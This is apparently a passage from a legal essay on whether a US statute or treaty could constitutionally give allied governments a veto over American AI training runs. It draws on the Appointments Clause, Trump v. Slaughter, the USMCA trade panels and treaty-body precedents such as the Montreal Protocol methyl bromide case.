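Formally appointing the British minister as a US officer would not secure Britain's veto. The Constitution does not require officers to be American citizens, so in theory the President could nominate the minister and the Senate could confirm the appointment. But the minister would then have to swear to support the US Constitution and, after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the President could fire the minister, ending Britain's veto, as soon as Britain used it against the President's wishes.

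The advisory veto easily satisfies these rules, because the allies would only investigate and report, which *Buckley* let the election commissioners keep doing. The remedy in *Arthrex* suggests that a judge might keep the binding veto but let the Secretary of Commerce overrule the allies. That would make the veto advisory, so the company would win its case but still need a federal permit.

### Inspectors at private chemical plants

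The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Clause applies to people who work for another government or an international body. Lawyers debated the question in the 1990s, when the Senate was considering the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty, inspectors from a new international organization would check private factories as well as military sites.

According to *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (Yoo, 1998), these inspectors could enter a plant, question its staff, read its records, take photographs and samples, and bring in testing equipment. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 10,000 American sites fell into the broadest category of plants open to inspection under the treaty. Any member country could also demand a "challenge" inspection of any place in the United States, and only a three-quarters vote of the organization's council could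 block it. The inspectors needed such broad access because a 1,600-square-foot laboratory could make 100 tons of chemical weapons in a year.

Yoo argued that the inspectors would be exercising federal power and that the Constitution therefore required their appointment under the Appointments Clause. He contrasted them with a delivery company, which can open a parcel because of its relationship with the customer, and with foreign police, who can search a house in their own country under their own law. An inspector could enter a factory in Ohio only because American law required the owner to open the gate. If the inspectors abused that power, the President could not fire them, Congress could not cut their budget, and American voters would have no official to remove.

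Yoo was writing about bills that Congress had not yet passed. The statute Congress eventually enacted gave American officials much more control. If an owner refuses consent, the government must get a warrant from an American judge. The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for testing. Supporters of the treaty disliked the last two provisions because other countries could claim the same exceptions. But those provisions weakened Yoo's objection, because the inspectors now depended largely on American permission. No court appears to have ruled on his objection.

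This argument is easier to make against a keyholder than against an inspector. An inspector finds facts that someone else must act on, while two refusals by allied keyholders would decide whether the company may train its model.

One of the repairs Yoo suggested for the treaty would help here. Inspectors could enter plants under contracts with the owners, so their right to enter would come from the owners' consent. A company could likewise agree by contract to respect an allied refusal, which is one form of the de facto veto. Yoo also proposed that prosecutors not use what the inspectors found. That would separate the inspections from punishment, but a veto needs a penalty to be binding.

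### The Justice Department's answer

The Justice Department told the same subcommittee that the Clause covers only people who hold a federal position. On this reading, the inspectors were not officers of the United States because they did not work for the federal government.

The department has held this view fairly steadily, though its wording has changed somewhat. In *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), the Office of Legal Counsel treated federal employment as part of the test. *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) called this an error and defined an office as a continuing position that holds some of the federal government's sovereign power. That definition could favor Yoo, because it emphasizes the power rather than the employer. In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel said the two opinions differed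 less than they seemed to. It now asks whether the position is "part of the federal government for constitutional purposes."

Congress cannot settle that question by how it labels an entity. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railroad, for rejecting his political billboard. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was nonetheless part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it to serve public goals and permanently controlled most of its board. The United States neither created nor controls a British ministry, so the minister is clearly outside the U.S. government.

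The text supports the department's view, since the Clause refers to officers "of the United States." In *Financial Oversight and Management Board v. Aurelius* (2020), the Court held that members of the board overseeing Puerto Rico's finances did not need Senate confirmation because their powers were mainly local. The Court contrasted officers of the national government with "officers exercising power of some other government."

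Yoo could use that last phrase too, because although the British minister works for another government, the power to stop a training run in Texas comes from American law. The 2025 opinion's answer is that when someone outside the government wields federal authority, the problem is an improper delegation of power, and the Appointments Clause does not apply. The company would still face the objection, but under another part of the Constitution.

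### Each reading against its hardest case

If the Clause never applies to outsiders, Congress could avoid it by giving them officials' powers. Yoo pointed out that Congress could have avoided *Buckley* by giving the election commissioners' powers to Common Cause, a private group that campaigns on political ethics. It could also put the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in charge of automatic spending cuts, or the American Bar Association in charge of courts-martial. It would be odd for the Constitution to regulate closely how officials are appointed but let Congress bypass officials altogether.

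The Justice Department's reading can answer most of this. *Lebron* covers an organization that is private only in name. For a real outsider, the 2025 opinion cites a rule that private bodies may help run a federal program only under a federal agency's supervision, so Common Cause could not run elections on its own. But the rule concerns private bodies, and the opinion does not say what rule applies when the outsider is a foreign government.

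The hardest case for Yoo is a power-planning council in the Pacific Northwest. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sells electricity from dams on the Columbia River. In 1980 Congress let Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington form the council to plan the region's power supply, with each governor appointing two members. Bonneville generally had to follow the council's plan when it acquired new power, and it needed a specific act of Congress to buy from a large new plant that did not fit the plan. The council also wrote energy-saving standards for new buildings, and Bonneville could add a surcharge to the bills of utilities whose areas did not meet them.

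Homebuilders sued, arguing that people with this much influence over a federal agency had to be officers of the United States. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning Council* (1986). The states appointed and paid the members and could remove them, so in the court's view the members drew their authority from the states, even though Congress had approved the arrangement and told Bonneville to respect the plan.

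Yoo had two replies to examples of this kind, although he directed them at state officials in general. He argued that state officials answer to American voters and that they use powers belonging to their own offices. The first reply holds for the council, but the second does not, because the governor of Oregon has no independent power to tell a federal agency which electricity to buy. That power came from the 1980 statute, and the Ninth Circuit still found no violation.

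A lawyer for the allies would cite this case first, and would argue that if members chosen by governors can constrain a federal agency, so can ministers chosen by a British prime minister. But the council could affect anyone who had to pay a surcharge only through Bonneville, which was led by a federal official, while the binding veto would act directly on a private company. The governors were also elected by the people of the four states, whereas people in Texas don't elect the British government.

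The Justice Department's reading is probably the better one, mainly because it gives effect to the words "of the United States." It also avoids an awkward result for the International Joint Commission, whose Canadian members the President does not appoint. Companies later used the Clause to challenge trade panels with Canadian members too. A court that accepted the department's reading would still have to consider whether the Constitution allows the President to lose control over the enforcement of federal law.

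### Federal law outside the President's control

*Printz v. United States* (1997), the usual starting point, concerned a 1993 statute that made local police chiefs and sheriffs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, mainly because Congress may not force state officers to run a federal program. The Court added that the statute left thousands of local officials to carry out federal law without "meaningful Presidential control," and that Congress could weaken the presidency by bypassing it this way.

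The dissenters in *Printz* answered that states run many federal programs voluntarily, and the President does not control the state officials who run them either. The majority accepted this but thought the danger was smaller when the states were free to refuse. Britain and Japan would also be volunteers, and if the veto rested on a treaty, a president would have negotiated it. *Printz* alone is therefore weak support for the company. But in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court said that a president cannot bind later presidents by giving up their powers.

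The objection became much stronger on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. In March 2025 President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. A 1914 statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and the President alleged none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court had unanimously upheld the same protection for the same commission because it considered the commission's work partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority in *Slaughter* held the protection unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

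Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and other officials only help exercise it, the President must be able to dismiss them. He relied heavily on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the President could already remove their heads. He also rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive. He wrote that an agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties" exercises executive power, whether it makes rules, decides cases or goes to court.

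Under this reasoning, an allied keyholder seems to be in a weaker constitutional position than Slaughter was. A president had nominated her, the Senate had confirmed her, and any president could have removed her for neglecting her duties, none of which is true of a minister in London. The older law would not have helped the allies much either, because when the Court upheld an independent prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it stressed that the Attorney General could still fire the prosecutor for good cause.

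Some of the history in the majority opinion also weighs against an allied veto. In the 1780s most state governors could act only with the consent of a council. Roberts explained that the framers had seen this arrangement fail and chose a president who could act without a council. If the President needed two foreign governments' consent to let a training run go ahead, those governments would have much the same power over training runs as the councils had over governors' decisions.

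The majority in *Slaughter* did not define the limits of executive power or settle the question of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It said that some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch might be different, and gave the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible example. On the same day, the justices voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to leave in place an order that kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads *Cook* as upholding the board's protection. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) more cautiously describes a narrow ruling that lets her lawsuit continue. The Congressional Research Service also notes that *Slaughter* did not explicitly address inferior officers.

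Supporters of an allied veto might invoke the exception for traditional functions, pointing to the Jay Treaty commissions, which date from Washington's presidency and had British members whom presidents could not dismiss. But those commissions did not tell private Americans what to do. The International Joint Commission is a closer match, but it is too recent. The boundary treaty that created it came more than twenty years after Congress created the first modern independent agency in 1887, and the majority in *Slaughter* did not think that even practice dating from 1887 could change the Constitution.

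Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions no way of removing officials except impeachment, and that people in the founding period disagreed about removal. Congress and many presidents had agreed for well over a century that some decisions should be kept at a distance from party politics. She asked why the central bank should be the exception, and predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to work out who else the President could fire.

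Her approach would suit the allies better because it leaves more to Congress and the President when they agree, as they would if they made a treaty and passed a statute to carry it out. But the dissenters probably shouldn't be counted as supporters of an allied veto, because they were defending officials whom American presidents appoint and can remove for misconduct.

### Whose power a refusal uses

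The allies can reasonably reply that *Slaughter* concerns the President's subordinates, and a British minister is not one. When Britain refuses consent, it makes a decision about its own security under its own constitution, and American law merely attaches a consequence. Prosecutors and Commerce Department officials, all under the President, would act against the company in Texas. American courts treated foreign wildlife rules similarly when they upheld convictions under the Lacey Act.

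This reply works best if the ally has something of its own to withhold. Japan could refuse to export chips, and Britain could refuse to let a company use data centers in Britain. Both would be using powers they had before any agreement with the United States, whereas a refusal under the binding veto would have no force without the agreement.

Written criteria would make the veto look more like a law that depends on a foreign event, but they would make the appointment and removal problem harder. The allies would be applying a standard set by Congress to an American company, which is very close to what *Slaughter* calls executive power. If the statute gave them no standard, they would look more like they were writing American law than enforcing it, and the limits on delegation would become the main obstacle. Keeping the criteria but leaving the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce avoids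 both problems.

Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* is a reason not to leave the standard out, because he wants the Court to follow its removal decision with stricter limits on the power that Congress delegates.

### A power to withdraw at any time

American soldiers have sometimes taken orders from foreign generals whom neither the President nor the Senate appointed to any American office. In the 1990s many members of Congress wanted to stop this. The Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping* reports that the House passed a restriction in 1995 but the Senate did not. President Clinton then vetoed a defense bill partly because it contained another such restriction.

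In May 1996 the Justice Department considered a bill that would have banned spending to put American troops under United Nations control in peacekeeping operations. *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996) concluded that the ban would be unconstitutional because it would interfere with the President's conduct of diplomacy and authority as Commander in Chief. Letting the President waive the ban after reporting to Congress would not make it constitutional.

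Under a policy Clinton had adopted in 1994, the President never gave up command. A foreign general could direct American units for a particular mission, but American officers kept reporting to their own superiors, and the United States could withdraw its troops at any time. The general's authority therefore lasted only as long as the President wanted, which is why an arrangement that looks like a large transfer of power can be consistent with a single executive.

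The opinion is the executive branch's view of its own powers, and courts have mostly avoided the subject. A court-martial convicted Michael New, an Army medic, after he refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. In 2001 the highest military court upheld the conviction but declined to decide whether the deployment was lawful. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because soldiers already take orders from the President, who can lend some of that authority to an ally. The President has no general power to tell a company what it may compute, so Congress would have to create that power first.

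Still, a right to withdraw would largely meet the objection based on *Slaughter*. If the President could cancel any allied refusal on the day it arrived, federal law would remain under presidential control. But people who propose an allied veto worry about a president who wants to misuse AI, and that president would cancel the refusal.

A compromise would let the President leave the whole arrangement but not overrule individual decisions. Leaving would be public and would free every company at once, so a president might hesitate to do it over one training run. This would preserve some of the restraint but might not satisfy the Court. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the government argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission could control an accounting board through the board's budget and powers. The Court answered that officials do not have real supervision over a board's members if they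 must "destroy the Board in order to fix it."

The notice period would also matter. A country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, while the Boundary Waters Treaty requires twelve months. With a year's notice, the refusal in Texas would stay in force for longer than most training runs take, and the President could not end it sooner. Congress would also have to write the statute so that the ban on training ended when the President withdrew from the treaty, because leaving a treaty does not repeal an act of Congress.

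## Trade panels with foreign members, from 1988

Under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, panels with Canadian or Mexican members can overrule two American agencies, and no American court can review the result. These binational panels date from a 1988 trade agreement with Canada. They would lose their power if the USMCA ended for the United States, because the act that implements it would lapse too, according to a note in title 19 of the U.S. Code. Opponents have asked a court at least four times to declare the panels unconstitutional, but no court has decided whether they are.

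### How a panel overrules an American agency

An antidumping duty is a tariff on goods that a foreign company sells in the United States at an unfairly low price, such as less than it charges at home. A countervailing duty is a tariff that offsets a foreign government's subsidy.

The Department of Commerce decides whether imports were dumped or subsidized, and the International Trade Commission decides whether they have injured or threaten an American industry. A company can normally challenge either agency's decision in the Court of International Trade, whose judges have life tenure under Article III, and then in a federal appeals court.

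*Why NAFTA Violates the Canadian Constitution* (Gesser, 1998) reports that Canadian negotiators in the 1980s believed national politics influenced American judges. They wanted new trade rules for both countries. The Americans refused to change their law, so the two sides kept their own laws and changed who would review decisions made under them. The arrangement was supposed to last up to seven years while they negotiated common rules. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) recounts that those rules never materialized and that NAFTA made the panels permanent and extended them to Mexico. *NAFTA/USMCA Dispute Settlement Mechanisms and the Constitution* (Baker and Keiser, 2019) notes that the USMCA kept NAFTA's text on the panels almost word for word.

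A company that took part in the agency's proceeding can demand a panel, and the other side must accept it. Each of the two governments names two members and can reject up to four of the other's candidates. The governments agree on the fifth member or draw lots to decide which of them will choose. The US Trade Representative picks the American members, many of whom are trade lawyers in private practice. Panelists may not take instructions from any government, and the President cannot remove one unless the other country agrees.

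The panel applies the law of the importing country, including its court precedents, to decide whether the agency acted lawfully. It can uphold the agency's decision or send it back, but it can't cancel a duty itself. If it sends the decision back, the agency must "take action not inconsistent with" the panel's ruling. Once someone requests a panel, American courts lose jurisdiction over the agency's decision, and they cannot review what the agency does to comply.

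The only appeal is to a committee of three judges or former judges, with at least one from each country. Only a government can appeal, and it must show something much worse than an ordinary legal mistake, such as gross misconduct by a panelist or a panel clearly exceeding its powers.

### The objections and the defense

Lawyers saw constitutional problems before Congress approved the first agreement. Foreign governments choose some of the panelists, yet a panel can overrule a Senate-confirmed Secretary of Commerce. In a law review debate excerpted in *Is NAFTA Chapter 19 Constitutional?*, Alan Morrison of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that only officers of the United States may give binding interpretations of American trade law that affect private parties. He wanted the courts to stop the panels before similar ones appeared in other international agreements. An allied compute veto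 would go much further than the panels he opposed.

The other objections were that Congress had taken these cases away from life-tenured judges and that the panels denied companies due process. Garman and Bell (2011), in *The North American Free Trade Agreement*, argue that panelists have reasons to be biased. Some practice before the agencies whose decisions they review, and they may want the government that appointed them to do so again. Private arbitrators can have similar incentives, but both sides normally agree to private arbitration.

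The Congressional Research Service reports that most scholars who studied the 1988 plan nevertheless thought it was constitutional. Some argued that panelists do not exercise authority under the laws of the United States, because they apply American law only as part of an international agreement that incorporates it. This argument is hard to accept, because an American statute requires the agencies to comply with the panels' decisions.

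William Davey, a law professor in the same debate as Morrison, argued on more practical grounds that panel decisions were "in reality only advisory" because neither a panel nor an American court could order the agencies to obey. If the agencies refused, Canada might abandon the agreement, but it could not force them to comply.

Davey was probably right that nobody could enforce a panel's decision in court. But officials must follow a statute even when no judge can make them. In 2004 the International Trade Commission reversed its own finding on Canadian lumber to comply with a panel. The reversal does not show that the US government agreed with the panel, because the government then challenged the panel's decision. Davey's argument also would not help defend the binding veto in Texas, because a federal court could order the company to stop.

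The Department of Justice's *Brief for Respondents* (2006), filed in the last of the four lawsuits, made a stronger case. It compared panelists to the merchant appraiser of 1890 because they serve for a single dispute and hold no continuing position. It also quoted Hamilton, who told critics of the Jay Treaty that its commissioners were "not in a strict sense OFFICERS" but arbitrators between two countries.

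The department relied on the history of tariffs to answer the other objections. In *Ex parte Bakelite Corp.* (1929), the Supreme Court held that Congress could leave customs disputes entirely to the executive branch. In *Norwegian Nitrogen Products Co. v. United States* (1933), it held that nobody has a legal right to keep an existing duty. Companies could not generally take antidumping and countervailing duty cases to court until 1979, so Congress was withdrawing a fairly recent privilege.

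These precedents provide strong support for the panels but would provide little for an allied veto. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own tribunals to fine people for fraud. The Court described tariffs as one of the fields where Congress has historically been able to keep disputes out of the courts. There is no such history for disputes over a company's use of its own computers, and the company has a much stronger claim to its machines than a lumber producer has to a tariff on its competitors.

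### Four lawsuits without an answer

Some lawyers doubted that due process allowed Congress to eliminate all judicial review, so Congress left one way to challenge the panel system itself. A party to a completed panel case has 30 days to sue in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

The National Council for Industrial Defense and others sued in 1992 without first going through a panel. They filed in a federal trial court because they also wanted to challenge the rule that they had to go through a panel before suing. The judge dismissed the case in May 1993 because only the D.C. Circuit could hear it.

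American lumber producers brought the next challenge, arguing that Canadian provinces subsidized their mills by charging too little for timber from public land. A panel of three Canadians and two Americans ordered Commerce to find no subsidy. The vote was three to two along national lines, according to the U.S. Lumber Coalition's *Why NAFTA Chapter 19 Must Be Eliminated* (2022). A challenge committee upheld the panel, but Malcolm Wilkey, a former D.C. Circuit judge, dissented and accused the Canadian panelists of reweighing the evidence themselves. Commerce revoked the duty in August 1994.

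The Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, which represented the producers, sued that September. It withdrew the suit in January 1995 after the American and Canadian governments began negotiating over lumber.

In *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997), a challenge to the panels failed because the plaintiff lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can probably remedy. The plaintiff, an association, said its members had lost jobs after panels overturned American duties. But it had no evidence that any member had ever taken part in a panel case, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had not shown how the panels had caused any particular member's loss.

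The court also upheld the requirement to go through a panel before suing, which it considered typical of American administrative law. But it warned that a statute that barred courts from hearing constitutional claims at all would raise serious due process concerns.

The lumber producers returned with a much better case in 2005. The United States had imposed duties of 27 percent on Canadian lumber in May 2002, partly because the International Trade Commission found that the imports threatened American producers. A panel of three Americans and two Canadians sent that finding back to the Commission several times. On August 31, 2004, the panel told the Commission to find that the evidence did not show a threat, and the Commission did so ten days later. A challenge committee upheld the panel in August 2005. The panel and the committee were both unanimous, so national loyalty does not explain this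 result, though it might explain the earlier one.

The coalition sued within weeks. It had been a party to the panel case and had lost a finding that protected its members from competition. But after the judges heard oral argument, the United States and Canada settled the dispute, and the United States permanently revoked the duties. In *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports v. United States* (2006), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because Congress had allowed only suits "regarding a determination" by one of the agencies, and the settlement had voided the Commission's determination. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the coalition still had standing.

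No court appears to have ruled on the panels since then. In a letter to the Trade Representative, the coalition, now called the U.S. Lumber Coalition (2025), asked the government not to extend the USMCA in the 2026 review unless Canada and Mexico agreed to abolish the panels. It also reserved the right to sue again if a panel ruled against it. In November 2025, ten panel reviews of lumber duties were pending. Panels are supposed to finish within 315 days, but only two lumber reviews had ended since the USMCA took effect in 2020, both because the parties dropped their claims.

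A new suit would have a better chance on at least one point, the complaint in the coalition's letter that the President cannot remove even an American panelist without Canada's consent. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Slaughter* have made that argument much stronger than it was in 2006, although *Slaughter* did not settle how far it applies to specialized courts.

### The backup provision

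Even if a challenger won, it might gain nothing. If the courts hold that Congress may not require the agencies to follow panel decisions, another part of the same statute, 19 U.S.C. § 1516a(g)(7), allows the President to "accept, as a whole," a panel's decision on behalf of the United States. The agency must then carry out the decision, and no court may review the President's acceptance or the agency's action.

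President Reagan used this power in section 3 of Executive Order 12662, which accepted all future panel decisions in case the backup ever took effect. President Clinton did the same in 1993 in Executive Order 12889. Both orders predate the USMCA, so a president might have to issue a new one for its panels.

Garman and Bell conclude that even a successful challenge would be essentially useless to the company that brought it. They also warn that a losing company would have to pay the other side's legal costs, but the statute applies that rule to other constitutional claims about duties, not to challenges to the panel system.

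Congress evidently took the risk of losing in court seriously, although the D.C. Circuit in 1997 saw no evidence that severe constitutional doubts had led Congress to create the special procedure for lawsuits. It is hard to explain why Congress provided a backup in case a court ruled the system unconstitutional unless someone there thought that could happen.

The backup is designed mainly to answer the objections about appointments and presidential control, by letting an elected American official decide whether the agencies must comply. It would not restore companies' access to a judge. The Department of Justice described panel decisions under the backup as recommendations and compared them to a commission's list of military bases to close, which the President had to accept or reject as a whole.

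Reagan's order weakens that description, since a president who accepts every decision in advance isn't considering any of them. The statute refers to accepting a decision within the time the panel sets for the agency, which suggests a separate choice in each case. The lumber producers argued in 2006 that the orders exceeded the President's authority, but the court did not decide that question. Still, a president can revoke an executive order at any time, so the President would keep the final decision, unlike under the main provision.

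Congress could give the binding veto in Texas a similar backup. If a court held that two allied refusals could not bind the company, the statute would let the President accept them and stop the training run. A president could promise in advance to accept every refusal, but could also revoke that promise.

### The tribunal for claims against Iran

The Supreme Court has come closest to approving a tribunal with foreign members in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned the Iran hostage settlement. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, had studied sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran and said it was owed more than $3 million. It sued in federal court and obtained orders freezing Iranian banks' property to secure payment. Under the settlement, the President cancelled such orders and sent the claims to the new Iran-US Claims Tribunal.

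The American and Iranian appointees choose the remaining third of the tribunal's members. Members sit in panels of three, and American courts may not review their decisions. The panels sometimes have to apply American contract law to an American company's claim, much as trade panels apply American tariff law.

The Supreme Court held that a statute on economic emergencies let the President cancel the freezing orders. No statute specifically authorized him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension, largely because of past practice and also because the tribunal could give the companies meaningful relief. The Court did not decide whether the suspension had taken the company's property, so the company could still seek compensation from the United States.

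Under this precedent, if an ally wrongly blocked a training run, a treaty could send the company's claim for money from that ally to an international tribunal. But the tribunal in The Hague decides only what one party owes another for past conduct. Although Dames & Moore could not use the court it preferred, no foreign official gained power over what the company could do in the United States.

### Reviewing a duty and stopping a training run

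The trade panels are a better precedent for a foreign role in current American regulation, but they leave the first decision to Americans. Commerce and the International Trade Commission investigate, hear from the companies and publish their findings before a panel becomes involved. The panel then decides whether the agencies followed American law and must explain its decision in writing. Under the binding veto, the allies would make the decision, using their own judgment about their security. The keyholders would also be governments, whereas panelists may not take orders from any government.

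Congress could stay much closer to the trade model. The Secretary of Commerce would license training runs under criteria in a statute, and an ally that objected to a license could appeal to a binational panel. The panel could send the decision back only if the Secretary had misapplied the law. Formally, the allies would have less than a veto. But panels can take a long time, as the lumber cases show. If the company could train during the appeal, the run might be over before the panel ruled, but if it had to wait, an ally could delay a run for a year or more by appealing.

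The company in Texas would have little trouble showing standing to challenge a binding veto, because the veto, enforceable under American law, would stop it from using its own machines as it wished. Getting an effective remedy would be harder, because the ban on training might survive even if a court struck down the veto. A chip supplier that lost an order, or a worker who lost a job, would have a weaker claim, closer to the one that failed in 1997.

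Congress could still decide where and when the company had to sue, as it did for the trade panels. The allies might also avoid a ruling by withdrawing their refusal. A defendant usually can't end a federal case just by stopping the conduct in dispute, because it could resume afterward. But if Congress copied the words "regarding a determination" from the trade statute, a court might follow the 2006 decision and dismiss the case once the allies consented. The allies could then allow the training run of any company that sued and keep their veto over everyone else.

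## Whether decisions of treaty bodies bind American courts and agencies, from 1988

American agencies must follow a trade panel's decisions because an act of Congress orders them to. Many other treaties set up a court, a council or a yearly meeting of governments to make decisions later, but neither the treaty nor a statute specifies what an American judge should do with those decisions. Negotiators could easily write an AI treaty that gives the allies a veto over AI training without specifying the veto's legal effect in the United States.

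In three important cases since 1988, people have asked American courts to enforce a decision of this kind, and each time they have lost.

### The World Court and the Contras

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and ordered it to stop immediately. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction. Congress then approved more money for the Contras, and the United States vetoed a United Nations resolution to enforce the judgment.

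In *Committee of U.S. Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan* (1988), organizations and Americans living in Nicaragua sued President Reagan over funding for the Contras. According to Mikva's opinion for the D.C. Circuit, some plaintiffs said the Contras had detained them, and the Contras had allegedly killed another plaintiff since the suit began. The plaintiffs argued that the UN Charter obliges its members to comply with World Court judgments, so officials who kept paying the Contras were breaking the law.

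The trial judge dismissed the case as a political question that courts should not decide. The D.C. Circuit thought this went too far but dismissed the case anyway. Wald (1989), in a case note of the same name, sets out its reasons. The statute funding the Contras was newer than the Charter and therefore prevailed over it. Individuals also could not enforce the Charter's promise, which nations had made to each other. Federal law lets people challenge agency action that is "not in accordance with law," but the plaintiffs could not base such a challenge on the World Court's judgment, because American courts could not enforce the duty to obey it.

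The last reason matters most for an allied compute veto, because it seems to apply even if Congress has not passed a newer statute. If an allied refusal had the same status as the World Court's judgment, nobody could use it to overturn a permit the Secretary of Commerce had granted.

### Pesticide limits from a meeting of governments

The closest American ruling to an allied veto concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that growers inject into soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also damages the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1987 the United States and 24 other countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to reduce such chemicals. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1988, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990.

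In 1997 the parties to the Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* explains that many growers had no good substitute and that the parties could not agree in advance on how best to end its use. The parties therefore provided that the ban would not apply "to the extent that the Parties decide" to permit production for uses they agreed were critical. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses to the extent consistent with the Protocol.

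American growers who wanted newly made methyl bromide after 2004 thus needed a decision from a meeting of the United States and foreign governments. The EPA invited applications in 2002, and its biologists and economists chose which ones to support. The United States then asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and held a special meeting the following March, where they accepted 8,942 metric tons for critical uses. Of this, 7,659 metric tons could come from new production and imports, and 1,283 had to come from existing stocks.

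The parties also attached conditions. Each country was supposed to allow new production only if its stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce how much they needed.

The EPA's rule of December 2004 adopted the parties' figures exactly. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency had ignored the conditions. The EPA would not disclose how much methyl bromide American companies had stored, but the evidence suggested they had at least enough for all the critical uses in 2005. The agency nevertheless allowed the full 7,659 metric tons of new production. It also let other users draw on the stored supply and did not check again whether 8,942 metric tons was the least that growers could manage with. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed amounts and that the rest of the parties' decision was only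 exhortation.

### Why the parties' decisions were not law

NRDC argued that Congress had told the EPA to stay within the Protocol, and that the Protocol left the size of the exemption to the parties. It concluded that the parties' decisions set the limits of the EPA's authority, and that a court should enforce them like any other limit in the Clean Air Act.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Randolph, who wrote the main opinion, held that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. In his view, the Protocol and the statute created a continuing political commitment among governments, which they would enforce through negotiation.

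Randolph reasoned that nothing in the Protocol suggested that later decisions would bind national courts. The Protocol's text also put no conditions on the exemption, so the parties were filling a gap when they added some, not interpreting existing terms. He called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree," which courts usually do not enforce even in an ordinary contract. He also pointed out that the EPA's rule was already in force when the parties met to set the exemptions for 2006, but they neither criticized it nor used the Protocol's procedure for dealing with violations.

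Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel without specifying how. Their representatives later agree at the United Nations to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would say this had changed American law.

That is surely right about the imaginary treaty, but NRDC's case was more difficult because the Protocol gave the parties a particular matter to decide and a federal statute required an American agency to stay within the Protocol. A closer comparison would be a treaty that left the speed limit to the three governments and an act of Congress that banned driving faster than that limit. Many people would then say that the meeting had changed American law, and would ask whether Congress could let it do so.

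### What the methyl bromide case left open

The D.C. Circuit recognized that constitutional question but chose not to answer it. Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other governments help change a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent. He thought treating them as law would raise serious questions about delegation, the procedures for making law and the separation of powers.

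Courts often prefer a reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional doubt. In the passage, the judges explain why they preferred their reading. The passage is not a holding that Congress lacks the power to make such decisions binding, and a company that cited it for that would be overstating it.

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but wrote separately to describe the holding as "precise and limited." He considered the case settled because the Protocol did not suggest that the decisions bound domestic courts and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in it. He thought a later agreement could matter if it did clarify such a term. In *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), for example, a court had relied partly on a later agreement among airlines to interpret a treaty on their liability to passengers. On this view, if an AI treaty limited "training runs" and the parties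 later agreed that the term included large adjustments to finished models, an American judge could take that agreement into account.

The two judges also disagreed about the Nicaragua case, which Randolph considered a close analogy and Edwards thought irrelevant because its outcome had depended on a newer statute. Randolph's view is stronger because, according to Wald, the D.C. Circuit also decided in that case, in 1988, that agencies do not act unlawfully merely by disregarding a World Court judgment. But Edwards was right that neither case settled whether the United States could make a tribunal's judgments binding at home by promising to obey them.

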